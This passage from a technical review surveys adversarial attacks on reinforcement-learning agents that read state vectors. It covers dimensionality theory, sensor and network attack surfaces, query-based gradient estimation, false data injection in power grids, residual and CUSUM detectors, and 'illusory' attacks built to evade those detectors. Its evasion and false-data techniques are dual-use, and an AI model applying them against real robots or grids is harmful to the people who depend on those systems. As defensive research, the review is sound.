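| Obstacles | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.588 | 0.486 | 3 |

AGMR reduced the reward by 36%, 24% and 45%, while random noise reduced it by about 2% at most. AGMR's lead over the best gradient attack is less certain, because there were only ten episodes and the results varied widely between them. The leads of 0.15, 0.07 and 0.10 have standard errors of roughly 0.12, 0.09 and 0.23, so chance could account for any of them. On flat ground, two of the gradient attacks also made the robot fall four times.

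The comparison includes eight gradient attacks but no learned adversary and no PA-AD, so it does not show whether AGMR is stronger than the planning attacks from 2021. AGMR may not be stronger, because it plans which inputs to change but still uses a one-step gradient to set the direction of every change. This gives it less freedom than an adversary that also learns the direction.

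## Are agents with few inputs harder to fool?

An agent that reads 11 numbers has far fewer inputs for an attacker to alter than one that reads 28,224 pixels. The usual argument that having fewer inputs makes an agent safer comes from work on image classifiers.

### A sum that grows with the number of inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear score *w·x*. If an attacker may move each of the *n* inputs by up to ε, the largest possible shift in the score is

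$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n,$$

where *m* is the average absolute weight. In the invented CartPole rule, *m* is 1.3, so a budget of 0.05 shifts the score by 0.26. A rule with the same average weight and 28,224 inputs would shift by about 1,835. No single input moves any further than before, but the effects add up.

Random errors mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and each input moves by ε in a random direction, the typical shift is only ε*m*√*n*. An attacker can therefore cause a shift √*n* times larger than random noise typically does, which is a factor of 2 for four inputs and 168 for an Atari screen. On this account, an agent with four inputs that copes easily with sensor noise should also cope with most attacks of the same size.

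Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. When they let every pixel change by a quarter of the brightness range, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read such images easily.

### Do the weights stay the same size?

The formula assumes that adding inputs leaves the average weight unchanged, and it ignores the score the attacker has to overcome. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the second objection, arguing that *w·x* also grows with the number of inputs, so the attacker may need a larger ε to reverse the decision. The paper also claims that linear models are not vulnerable to adversarial examples at all, which is hard to reconcile with the result on 3s and 7s. The objection is still sound, because extra inputs make a linear decision easier to reverse only if the sum of absolute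 weights grows faster than the score.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain how vulnerability depends on the number of inputs, *d*, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. A network usually starts with random weights of typical size 1/√*d*, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. The sum of *d* absolute weights is then about *d* × 1/√*d* = √*d*, while the score from an ordinary input stays about the same size because its positive and negative terms partly cancel. Vulnerability to a fixed ℓ∞ budget therefore grows with √*d* rather than *d*. This reduces the predicted difference between CartPole and an Atari screen from a factor of 7,056 to 84.

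Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √*d* rule for most common feedforward networks, but only before training. In their experiments on image classifiers, the effect persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but faded and eventually vanished as they penalised steep responses more heavily. Even on this theory, having many inputs makes a network vulnerable only if its responses are still steep after training.

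*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear account more directly. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at edges, and under the linear account an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. The paper reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This rules out the literal version of the account. It is weaker evidence against the √*d* rule, because the path between the two images can cross many edges while the network's overall slope changes little, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that slopes at the original image closely predicted the harm.

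### Theorems about the data

Other arguments do not depend on the network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider examples in a cube with one dimension for each input, each running from 0 to 1. They prove that, for any classifier, if no class is packed too densely into a small region, most examples are either misclassified or close to a point that the classifier puts in another class. As *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result, the probability that an example is one or the other approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, provided the density of the class stays bounded.

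The reason is that a change of fixed ℓ2 length covers a smaller fraction of the input space as the number of inputs grows. The diagonal of the unit cube has length √*n*, which is 2 for four inputs and 168 for an Atari screen, so a change of length 0.5 is a quarter of the way across the first cube and a negligible distance in the second. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar theorems for points spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube. They show that however the space is divided into a few sizeable regions, most points are close to a point in a different region. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a classifier that separates two concentric spheres, and found that it can make very few errors and still have one close to almost every point.

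These theorems assume that the data spread through all the available dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that images do not, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and become more so at higher resolution. The same objection applies to robots. When a Walker2d agent has a steady gait, its 17 inputs repeat roughly the same cycle of values, which fills very little of the 17-dimensional space. The guarantees on the cube are also weaker for ℓ∞ changes, which most experiments on agents use.

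The theorems show that many inputs can make adversarial examples unavoidable, but not that few inputs make them rare. CartPole has only four inputs, but a good agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so it spends most of its time close to the boundary between pushing left and pushing right.

### How far each budget reaches

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a perturbed reading can be at most an ℓ2 distance of ε√*d* from the true one. The table gives this maximum distance for the budgets that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020.

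| Task | Inputs | ε | Unit of ε | Reach, ε√*d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 | standard deviations | 0.60 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | standard deviations | 0.25 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | standard deviations | 4.97 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | standard deviations | 0.21 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | standard deviations | 2.11 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | standard deviations | 1.45 |
| Atari, one frame | 7,056 | 1/255 | share of the pixel range | 0.33 |
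| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | 1/255 | share of the pixel range | 0.66 |

The usual four-frame Atari input gives a reach of 0.66, more than twice Hopper's 0.25. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents on single frames, so the reach in their experiments was 0.33 if each frame had the usual 84 × 84 pixels.

The two figures have different units, so the larger Atari figure does not mean that the Atari attacker makes the larger change. Hopper's reach is in standard deviations, and a normalised vector with 11 entries has a typical length of √11, or 3.3. Hopper's attacker can therefore change the reading by 7.5% of its usual variation, which equals ε because the √*d* cancels. If a typical pixel has a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range, the usual variation of a four-frame input is 16.8, and a reach of 0.66 is 3.9% of it. Relative to usual variation, Hopper's attacker then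 makes the larger change. This conversion fails for real Atari games, because many pixels never change and have a standard deviation of zero.

Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack changed each pixel only slightly, but it lowered an undefended Pong agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. In Freeway, another Atari game, the score fell from 34 to 0. These results fit the idea that having many inputs helps an attacker, but they don't test it, because games and walking robots differ in too many other ways.

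Hopper and Humanoid make a somewhat fairer comparison. Both tests used PPO agents and a budget of 0.075 standard deviations, but Humanoid has 34 times as many inputs. The √*d* rule therefore predicts that the Humanoid agent's output will shift almost six times as far. The most damaging attack lowered the average return by 77% on Hopper and by 83% on Humanoid. The two agents may differ more in how easily they can be disturbed than these similar losses suggest, because a stronger attack can do little more once a robot has fallen over. Still, having only 11 inputs gave the Hopper agent no useful protection.

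### A pendulum with four inputs

InvertedPendulum, the pole-balancing task on which Robust Sarsa cut a DDPG agent's return from the full 1,000 points to 92, has as few inputs as CartPole. At the same budget of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues' five attacks left these average returns:

| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 1,000 |
| Critic from training | 1,000 |
| MAD | 1,000 |
| Robust Sarsa with MAD | 1,000 |
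| Robust Sarsa | 92 |

The agent looked perfectly safe under four of the five attacks. Under the fifth, Robust Sarsa, the return had a standard deviation of only 1, so the pole fell at almost the same moment in every episode.

The linear account does not explain a gap this wide between random noise and an attack. With four inputs and a linear policy, choosing the signs deliberately at most doubles the typical shift from random signs. But that limit applies to a single decision, and the attacker chooses four errors at every step, or 368 over 92 steps. Random errors push the cart left at some steps and right at others, so they largely cancel over time, while an attacker can keep pushing the same way until the pole falls.

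The budget of 0.3 is large, six times the one for Walker2d, so the result does not show that tiny errors are enough to make an agent fail. Even with this budget, an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained to respond more smoothly to its inputs kept the full 1,000 points under all five attacks.

### A robot that freezes when someone stands in a corner

Some attackers cannot put false numbers into a victim's state vector, but can change the true ones by moving within the victim's view. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) tests whether this works on an agent with few inputs and perfect information.

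In the simulated task, a robot carries two boxes to a cart. It earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, up to 6 in total, and loses 0.005 at each step. A simulated human moves on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The robot's input is 12 numbers: the positions of the robot, the human, the two boxes and the cart, and how many boxes the robot and the human are each holding. The human cannot get in the way, so the human's position is irrelevant to the task.

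Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO, each alongside a human who moved at random. For each robot, they trained three adversarial humans, whose reward was the negative of the robot's. They ran 30 episodes for each pairing. All the robots scored close to the maximum with the random human. Their average returns fell by up to 126% against their own adversaries, so the worst-affected robot lost more in time penalties than it earned. In a typical failure, the human loitered near a corner and the robot stopped moving for the rest of the episode.

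Some adversaries also worked on robots they had not been trained against. One trained against the fourth robot cut the third robot's return by 6.05 points. An attacker may therefore not need access to the victim.

The human's position makes up only two of the 12 inputs, but the attacker could move it across the whole permitted area. The inputs reported these large movements accurately, whereas the earlier attacks falsified every input by a small amount. This attack probably also exploited a different weakness, the robots' lack of experience with humans near the edges, which a human moving at random rarely reaches. Training had not reduced the weights on the human's position to zero, so an unfamiliar position could still affect the robot's actions.

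Lim and Soh trained new robots alongside a human who covered more ground by walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time. The effect disappeared, and the lowest average return in any pairing was 5.27. It is unclear whether they trained new adversaries against these robots. If they reused the old adversaries, a new one might still find a weakness.

### Humanoids and ants

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence that more inputs make an agent easier to fool. The experiments used two-player games between simulated robots, and Lim and Soh built on this work. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, using only the victim's actions and the outcome of each game.

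In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An adversarial blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This blinded runner did worse than before against ordinary blockers but won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by affecting the runner's observations rather than by physically blocking it.

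Unlike a direct perturbation, this attack leaves all of the runner's readings true. The adversary can change only the readings that describe its own body, by moving, and those changes are limited by physics rather than by a budget ε. A contorted body on the ground may be very far from anything the runner saw in training, but unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the same runner.

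Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of input size by comparing two versions of a sumo game, one between humanoids and one between four-legged Ants. The adversary's joint positions make up 24 of a humanoid victim's inputs and 15 of an Ant victim's. The adversary won much less often in the Ant version, and they take this as support for their hypothesis that an agent becomes more vulnerable as the adversary controls more of its inputs.

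The evidence for that hypothesis is thin. Going from 15 inputs to 24 multiplies the possible shift by 1.6 under the linear account and by 1.3 under the √*d* rule, and neither factor obviously explains a large drop in the win rate. The three humanoid victims also varied widely. The first fell over in 88% of its games, while adversaries trained against the other two won 62% and 45%, less often than the best ordinary opponents. Humanoids fall over far more easily than four-legged Ants, and this alone could produce the difference in a game that a robot loses by falling.

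### What else changes between tasks

Stability matters outside sumo too. Hopper and Reacher both have 11 inputs, but Zhang and colleagues gave Reacher's attacker a budget 20 times as large, presumably because smaller errors did little harm. Reacher's arm can miss its target and try again, but Hopper is a one-legged robot that falls over if it leans too far. If an error in balance grows by 5% at each step, it is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps, regardless of how many inputs the agent has.

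The steepness of the policy can also matter more than the number of inputs. Under the √*d* rule, doubling every slope in a network has the same effect as quadrupling its inputs. Training methods can easily change the slopes that much, as the two InvertedPendulum agents show. Pattanaik and colleagues' comparison of deep networks with smoother radial basis functions on small tasks also suggests that steepness matters.

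Extra inputs may also repeat information that the agent already has, and their effect on robustness depends on how the network weights them. Suppose the CartPole agent gets a second, identical sensor for the pole's angle. If training splits the original weight of 3.0 into 1.5 and 1.5, the sum of absolute weights stays at 5.2, and the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the example decision is still 0.042. An attacker who controls only one of the two sensors has half as much influence through the angle. But training could equally produce weights of 6 and −3. The policy then behaves as before while the two readings match, but an attacker can make them differ. Because the sum of absolute weights is now 11.2, a change of 0.020 is enough to flip the decision.

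Additional inputs can therefore make a network more vulnerable, but they do not necessarily do so. The robots that froze had a similar problem, because their training had not pushed the weights on an irrelevant input to zero.

### Varying only the number of inputs

A fair test would keep the robot, its physics, its reward and its training method the same, and change only the inputs. Ant is convenient for this because it can run with 27 inputs, or with 111 when contact forces are added. If the √*d* rule carries over to trained agents, an attacker should be able to shift the actions of the 111-input version about twice as far at the same ℓ∞ budget. At the same ℓ2 budget, the number of inputs should make almost no difference, because the Euclidean length of the weights stays roughly constant as inputs are added. Testing both budgets would separate the effect of the inputs themselves from the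 larger total perturbation that an ℓ∞ limit allows on a longer vector.

Contact forces also carry new information, so a second comparison should add either copies of existing inputs or numbers unrelated to the task. Results vary so much between training runs that each version would need many agents, matched for their return without an attack. The experimenters would also have to measure how sharply each trained network's output changes with its input.

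The number of inputs the agent reads and the number the attacker can change matter separately. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) describes a way to isolate the second number in image classifiers. The network always receives 150,528 values, but the attacker can alter them only within a smaller subspace. The equivalent for Ant would be to train one agent on all 111 inputs and let the attacker alter 5, 20 or 80 of them.

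The choice of attack could skew the results of either experiment. A learned adversary that outputs one number per input might do less harm to the agent with more inputs only because the adversary trained badly. PA-AD mostly avoids this problem because its director's task does not grow with the number of inputs.

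## Could this be done to a real system, and be detected?

On a physical machine, the entries of a state vector come from several sources, and an attacker who can reach one may be unable to reach the others.

### Where the numbers come from

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked two controllers for ANYmal, the four-legged robot that Zhang, Duan and colleagues later used in simulation. The simpler controller takes 48 numbers as input.

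| Inputs | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and velocities | 24 | sensors in the joints (encoders) |
| Direction of gravity, body velocity | 9 | state estimator |
| Commanded velocity | 3 | a user or navigation software |
| Previous joint targets | 12 | the controller's own last output |

A state estimator is a program that combines readings from several sensors to estimate quantities that none of them measures well alone, such as the body's tilt. The more advanced controller also reads 208 samples of terrain height, a short history of joint readings and targets, and its gait phase, for 341 input numbers in total.

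To interfere with a sensor, an attacker needs physical access to it or a way to influence what it measures. Such interference gives only rough control over the state vector. The estimator smooths its inputs, so a rapidly changing error may never reach the policy. One false signal can also shift several estimated quantities, in proportions the attacker does not choose.

Some systems send their readings over a network to a policy running on another computer. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle that sends its camera feed to a server over a wireless link. A state vector could be sent the same way. An attacker on the link would have to alter each message so that it still passes authentication, and deliver it before the policy's next decision.

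An attacker inside the control computer could change any entry, including the 12 previous joint targets, which never leave that computer. But an attacker with that much access could probably send commands straight to the motors. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) similarly point out in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need to compute perturbations. Small false readings are most useful to an attacker who can change the readings but not control the motors, or who wants the failure to look like an accident.

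### Worst-case errors as a safety test

Searching for harmful errors can be worthwhile even without an attacker, because sensors err on their own and an engineer may want to know the worst that an ordinary error could do. Shi and colleagues ran this kind of test, so they limited their adversary to conditions that the robot might encounter in the field.

The adversary could falsify estimates of the body's orientation, which are much less accurate than encoder readings. It was not allowed to alter the encoder readings, because modern encoders have negligible errors. It could also change the commanded velocity, by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction and 0.5 rad/s in turning, and push on the robot's feet to imitate stumbling and slipping.

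Shi and colleagues trained the adversary with PPO, as Zhang and colleagues had done, but with a different reward. A walking robot earns most of its reward for moving at the commanded speed, so an adversary that minimises that reward may only slow the robot down. Shi and colleagues instead penalised the adversary for every step before the robot fell or hit its body on something. To guide the early stages of training, they also gave the adversary smaller rewards for tilting the robot's body, shaking it and overloading its joints.

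The first adversaries jumped between the largest positive and the largest negative error, which real orientation errors do not do. To prevent these jumps, Shi and colleagues penalized the adversary network's weights, which limits how sharply its output can change when the robot's state changes. The resulting errors vary smoothly and still make the controller fail in simulation.

The advanced controller had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. Shi and colleagues report that a sequence of small errors can destabilise it even on flat ground. They also validated the attack on a real ANYmal, but without the pushes, which they could apply only in simulation. This is much stronger evidence of a practical problem than a drop in return on Hopper. But the adversary could change commands as well as readings, so we can't conclude from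 a fall that orientation errors alone would have been enough to cause it.

The later simulated attack on ANYmal by Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) is less realistic, because 24 of the 34 inputs it altered were joint angles and speeds. If joint encoders are as accurate as Shi and colleagues say, ordinary sensor error would not produce those changes, so an attacker would have to falsify the encoder signals.

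A robot that passes such a test may still have weaknesses. In a simpler experiment, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that could push the body to only one side, then retrained the controller to withstand it. A new adversary that could push either way made the retrained controller fail again, mostly by pushing in the other direction.

### Learning the policy by watching

An attacker without the victim's weights can compute perturbations on a substitute network and apply them to the victim. The usual substitute is another agent trained on the same task, which requires access to the environment. Inkawhich and colleagues studied attackers who lack that access and instead eavesdrop on a working agent. These attackers can read and alter the agent's observations, but may not be able to read its actions or rewards.

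| What the attacker can read | What the substitute learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Observations only | the next observation |
| Observations and rewards | the future reward |
| Observations and actions | the agent's next action |

Inkawhich and colleagues tested these substitutes on DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games. The network that predicted actions was the best of the three, and its perturbations did about as much harm as those from a full substitute agent. The network that predicted the next observation was usually the weakest, but its perturbations still lowered the agent's score, even though it had learned nothing about the agent's goal. An iterative attack often transferred no better than a single gradient step. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute.

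All these agents read pixels. Predicting a robot's action would mean producing a list of torques from a short list of numbers, which should take a smaller network. The 2026 attack on black-box robot controllers described earlier also starts from recordings and a substitute policy.

### Learning the policy by asking

Some attackers can send inputs to the victim and read its outputs. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two cases in which this could happen: a company may ship a copy of the agent to its customers, or offer it as an online service. The attacker can then estimate the gradient of an objective *J* by moving one input at a time:

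$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{J(s+h e_i)-J(s-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where *h* is a small number and *eᵢ* is a vector with 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries for each input. An 84 × 84 image needs 14,112 queries, HalfCheetah's 17 inputs need 34, and Hopper's 11 need 22. For the invented linear CartPole rule, eight queries to its score would reveal all four weights exactly. A short state vector makes this kind of attack far cheaper.

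Pan and colleagues attacked DDPG agents on both robots, with observations scaled from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 or 0.01. The table gives the reward over the first 500 steps. For the last column, the attacker estimated gradients on a few early observations and added one fixed perturbation to all the later ones.

| Task | ε | No attack | White-box | Substitute agent | Queries at every step | Fixed, from early queries |
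|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 | 8,264 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 | 1,498 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 | 1,844 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 1,711 | 1,719 |

At the larger budget, the attackers without the weights did almost as much harm as the white-box attacker. At the smaller budget on HalfCheetah, the substitute-model attack did more harm than the white-box attack, and the query-based attack did much less, even though an accurately estimated gradient should give nearly the same perturbation as the real one. The published table doesn't report the spread between runs, so some of these differences may be chance. The Hopper results are too similar to rank the attacks, perhaps because the robot fell in much the same way each time.

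The attacker needs more than the agent's motor commands. Pan and colleagues choose a target action with a low Q-value and measure how close the agent's action comes to it. A deployed DDPG policy does not output Q-values, so the attacker would also need the critic or a substitute for it. If a discrete agent returns only its chosen action, the attacker's gradient estimate will usually be zero.

To make queries, the attacker also needs a copy of the agent to run separately, because a working Hopper would act on the 22 trial readings. Pan and colleagues attacked a physical robot by placing a printed patch in its view, but that robot steered by camera.

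### One perturbation, prepared in advance

Tekgul and Marchal wanted an attack fast enough to run during an episode, so they adapted the universal perturbation from image classification. A universal perturbation is a single change that works on many inputs. To build one, the attacker records one episode, copies the victim's critic, and goes through the recorded states. Whenever the current perturbation fails to lower the critic's value enough, the attacker adds the smallest change that does and clips the result to the budget. The attacker stops once the perturbation works on 95% of the states.

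Adding the same numbers to a state vector at every step has the same effect as a fixed sensor bias. For example, a knee angle might always read one degree too high and a forward speed slightly too low. Poor calibration causes the same kind of error.

Tekgul and Marchal attacked the PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had released for Walker2d and Humanoid. Preparing a fixed perturbation took about 9 seconds for Walker2d and 36 for Humanoid. Adding it to a reading took about 0.03 milliseconds, and the attacker had 7.9 milliseconds at each step. Computing a new FGSM perturbation took only 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds, so speed was not a decisive advantage. It matters more in practice that, once the fixed perturbation has been computed, the attacker can apply it without knowing the true state.

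Tekgul and Marchal tried ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.2 and averaged results over 50 episodes. FGSM did the most harm on Humanoid. On Walker2d, the fixed perturbation did more harm than FGSM once the budget reached 0.12. They conclude that attacks of this kind need a budget of about 0.2 to be effective. Robust Sarsa removed 80% of a Walker2d agent's return with a quarter of that budget.

These attacks may be weak because they all lower the critic's estimate *V(x)*, which need not make the agent act badly, as with the critic attack discussed earlier. Tekgul and Marchal suggest targeting the policy's actions instead, but leave that to later work. When Pan and colleagues targeted the agent's actions in HalfCheetah, a fixed perturbation had no effect at a budget of 0.005 but removed 82% of the reward at 0.01. Pan and colleagues' budgets are shares of an input's range, so they are not directly comparable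 with Tekgul and Marchal's.

A policy can also partly compensate for a constant error. If an attacker subtracts 0.05 from every normalised input of the invented CartPole rule, the score is always 0.26 too low. When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is momentarily still, the rule switches between left and right at a lean of about 0.25° instead of 0°, so it still pushes the correct way for any larger lean. An attacker who can change the error at each step has many more chances to cause a wrong push.

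### Checking each reading against the last

A defender can compare each reading with the ones before and after it. In CartPole, a time step lasts 0.02 seconds, and the simulator computes the next angle by adding 0.02 times the current angular speed. For reported angles θ and angular speeds ω, the defender can therefore calculate

$$r_t=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t-0.02\,\omega_t .$$

This difference between a reading and its prediction is called a residual. Without an attack, it is zero in the simulator.

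The ℓ∞ attack that flipped the example decision shifted the angle by 0.0021 rad, or 0.12°. If an attacker makes that error positive at one step and negative at the next, the reported angle changes by an extra 0.0042 rad in 0.02 seconds, which implies an extra 0.21 rad/s of angular speed. To hide the jump, the attacker would have to change the reported angular speed by the same 0.21 rad/s. With the standard deviation assumed earlier, the attack's budget allows a change of only 0.021 rad/s, a tenth of that.

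Real sensors are noisy, so one odd residual is weak evidence of an attack. If random errors in the angle have a standard deviation of 0.002 rad, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.0028 rad, and an extra 0.0042 rad could be due to chance. But the attack makes the average squared residual more than three times as large, which is easy to notice over the 50 readings in one second.

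Control engineers have long used residuals to find faulty sensors. A model predicts the next reading from the current one and the action, and a test raises an alarm when the error is too large. One common rule, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up evidence over time:

$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+z_t-b),\qquad \text{alarm if } g_t>h.$$

Here *z_t* measures how unusual the latest residual is, *b* is set slightly above the normal average of *z_t*, and *h* is the alarm threshold. With only ordinary noise, *g* stays near zero, but a small, persistent discrepancy makes it grow. A lower *h* catches attacks sooner but causes more false alarms.

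Fixed biases are harder to detect. A constant error in the angle cancels out of θₜ₊₁ − θₜ and leaves the residual unchanged. A more complete model would also predict how gravity accelerates the pole, but an angle error of 0.0025 rad changes the predicted angular speed by only about 0.0008 rad/s per step. A constant error in the angular speed is easier to detect than one in the angle. If the reported speed is always 0.025 rad/s too high, adding up the reported speeds over one second gives a rotation 0.025 rad larger than the reported angles show.

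### False readings that agree with each other

In control engineering, falsifying measurements is called false data injection. Power grids are a standard example, because their meters cover a wide area and send readings to a control centre. Suppose 100 MW flows into a junction and leaves along two lines carrying 60 MW and 40 MW. If an attacker raises the first outgoing reading to 65 MW, the outflow no longer matches the inflow, and a residual test can detect the error. If the attacker also raises the inflow reading to 105 MW, the readings match again and the test can't detect the change.

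Such estimators use a linear model of the measurements, *z* = *Hx* + noise, where *x* is the true state of the grid and *H* describes how each meter depends on it. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the measurements and checks the residual *z* − *H*x̂. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the measurements, for any vector *c*, the estimate moves by exactly *c* and the residual stays the same. The attacker needs to know *H* and to control every meter for which *Hc* is not zero.

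In the 2026 study of voltage control described earlier, the attacks could alter only the voltage magnitudes. If the agent's other inputs include power flows that depend on those voltages, the false voltage readings could contradict the power flow readings.

A defender can also watch the agent's actions. Tekgul and Marchal's detector, AD³, learns how often one action normally follows another and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It detected every attack in Pong without a false alarm, but they tested it only on Atari games. It did worse in Breakout, where attacked episodes often ended before it had recorded enough actions. In Pong it ignored the first 400 steps of each episode, and a walking robot under attack could fall before then. Tekgul and Marchal also note that an attacker could avoid detection by interfering less often, but would then do less harm.

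### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, extend the idea of consistent false readings to whole episodes. Their attacker tries to minimise the victim's return while keeping the sequence of readings and actions statistically close to what the victim would see without an attack:

$$\min_{\nu}\ \text{return under attack}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu\big)\le\kappa .$$

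Here ρ is the distribution of those sequences without the attack, ρ_ν is their distribution under the attack, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If κ is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no test based on the victim's own readings and actions can do better than guessing.

Their smallest example has a single decision. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. An ordinary attacker always reports the wrong state, which reduces the average return from 1 to 0. But the victim then reads A in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third, so counting how often each state is reported would expose the attack. To keep these frequencies normal, the attacker reports B whenever the state is A, but reports A in only half of the episodes that start in B. The victim then reads the true state in a third of episodes and its average return is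 1/6, so avoiding detection reduces the damage by a sixth.

In CartPole, the starting readings are symmetric around zero, so a lean to the left is as likely as an equal lean to the right. The attacker reverses the signs of the first reading and starts a simulation from that false state. At each step, the attacker applies the victim's real push to the simulated cart and gives the victim the simulated reading. The victim therefore balances the simulated pole, and the real pole falls after 30 steps on average.

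Close to the upright position, the real and simulated states both follow roughly the same linear rule, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *As*ₜ + *Ba*ₜ. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}=A\,(s_t-\hat s_t).$$

The push *a* cancels out, so the victim cannot correct the gap, which grows the way an unbalanced pole falls. In a system that naturally returns to rest, the gap would shrink and the same attack would do little harm.

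This "perfect" attack has to replace the whole state vector. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained adversaries to work within an ℓ2 budget, on observations divided by their largest absolute value. During training, a penalty grew whenever the false readings strayed too far from the values predicted from the previous false reading and the victim's action. This is close to the attacker running a residual test on its own readings.

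They compared these attacks with Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary. The victim's detector predicted each new reading and used a CUSUM rule set to give false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes. The table shows the average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Learned adversary | Illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.05 | 500 | 9.4 (80.5%) | 12.9 (1.5%) |
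| CartPole | 0.2 | 500 | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) |
| Pendulum | 0.05 | −189 | −797 (76.3%) | −524 (0%) |
| Pendulum | 0.2 | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) |

In CartPole, avoiding detection barely weakened the attack. The pole stayed up two to four steps longer, and the detector flagged attacked episodes about as rarely as normal ones. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a rod upright and hold it there, the illusory attack caused 55% of the ordinary attack's loss at the smaller budget and 66% at the larger one. Avoiding detection weakened the attack more in HalfCheetah, where, at a budget of 0.05, the learned adversary reduced the return to −1,571 and the illusory attack only to −181. The detector flagged the learned adversary in every episode and the illusory attack in none.

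An attack can succeed even if it is detected. An attacked CartPole episode of nine steps lasts less than 0.2 seconds, so an alarm would help only if a backup controller could take over almost immediately. When Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted their scores for detection, they assumed that an attack achieved nothing in any flagged episode, which favors the defender.

They also showed videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten people who were unfamiliar with such attacks. The participants usually found the ordinary attacks suspicious, but they were about as likely to accept an illusory attack as an unattacked episode. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

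These experiments favor the attacker. It knows exactly how the simulated environment moves from one state to the next, and Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted its limit κ to the sensitivity of the detector it had to evade. On a physical robot, the attacker would have only an approximate model, and the model's errors would appear in the residuals. The attack also has to account for every source of information the detector uses. A separate camera that the attacker cannot tamper with would show the real pole falling while the reported angle stayed near zero.

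## Which defences work on state vectors?

A defender can train the agent so that false readings do less harm, or filter the readings before they reach a trained agent. The most direct training method is to attack the agent while it learns. Adding adversarial images to the training data makes image classifiers more robust, and early work on agents copied this method.

### Training under attack

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents under the critic attack, which shows the agent the nearby reading with the lowest value *V(x)*. They attacked either half or all of the training steps. The table gives the natural return of each trained agent.

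| Task | Ordinary training | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

None of the agents attacked during training learned its task, although the same attack hardly harms an ordinary Walker2d agent that has finished training.

The collapse did not recur when Zhang and colleagues again trained PPO agents by the method of Pattanaik and colleagues for their 2021 paper. The natural return was 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d. They do not explain the difference, which may come from the software or the training settings. Under the strongest attack, the agents' returns fell to 291 and 733, lower than the 636 and 1,086 of agents with no defence.

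### Why attacked experience can stop an agent from learning

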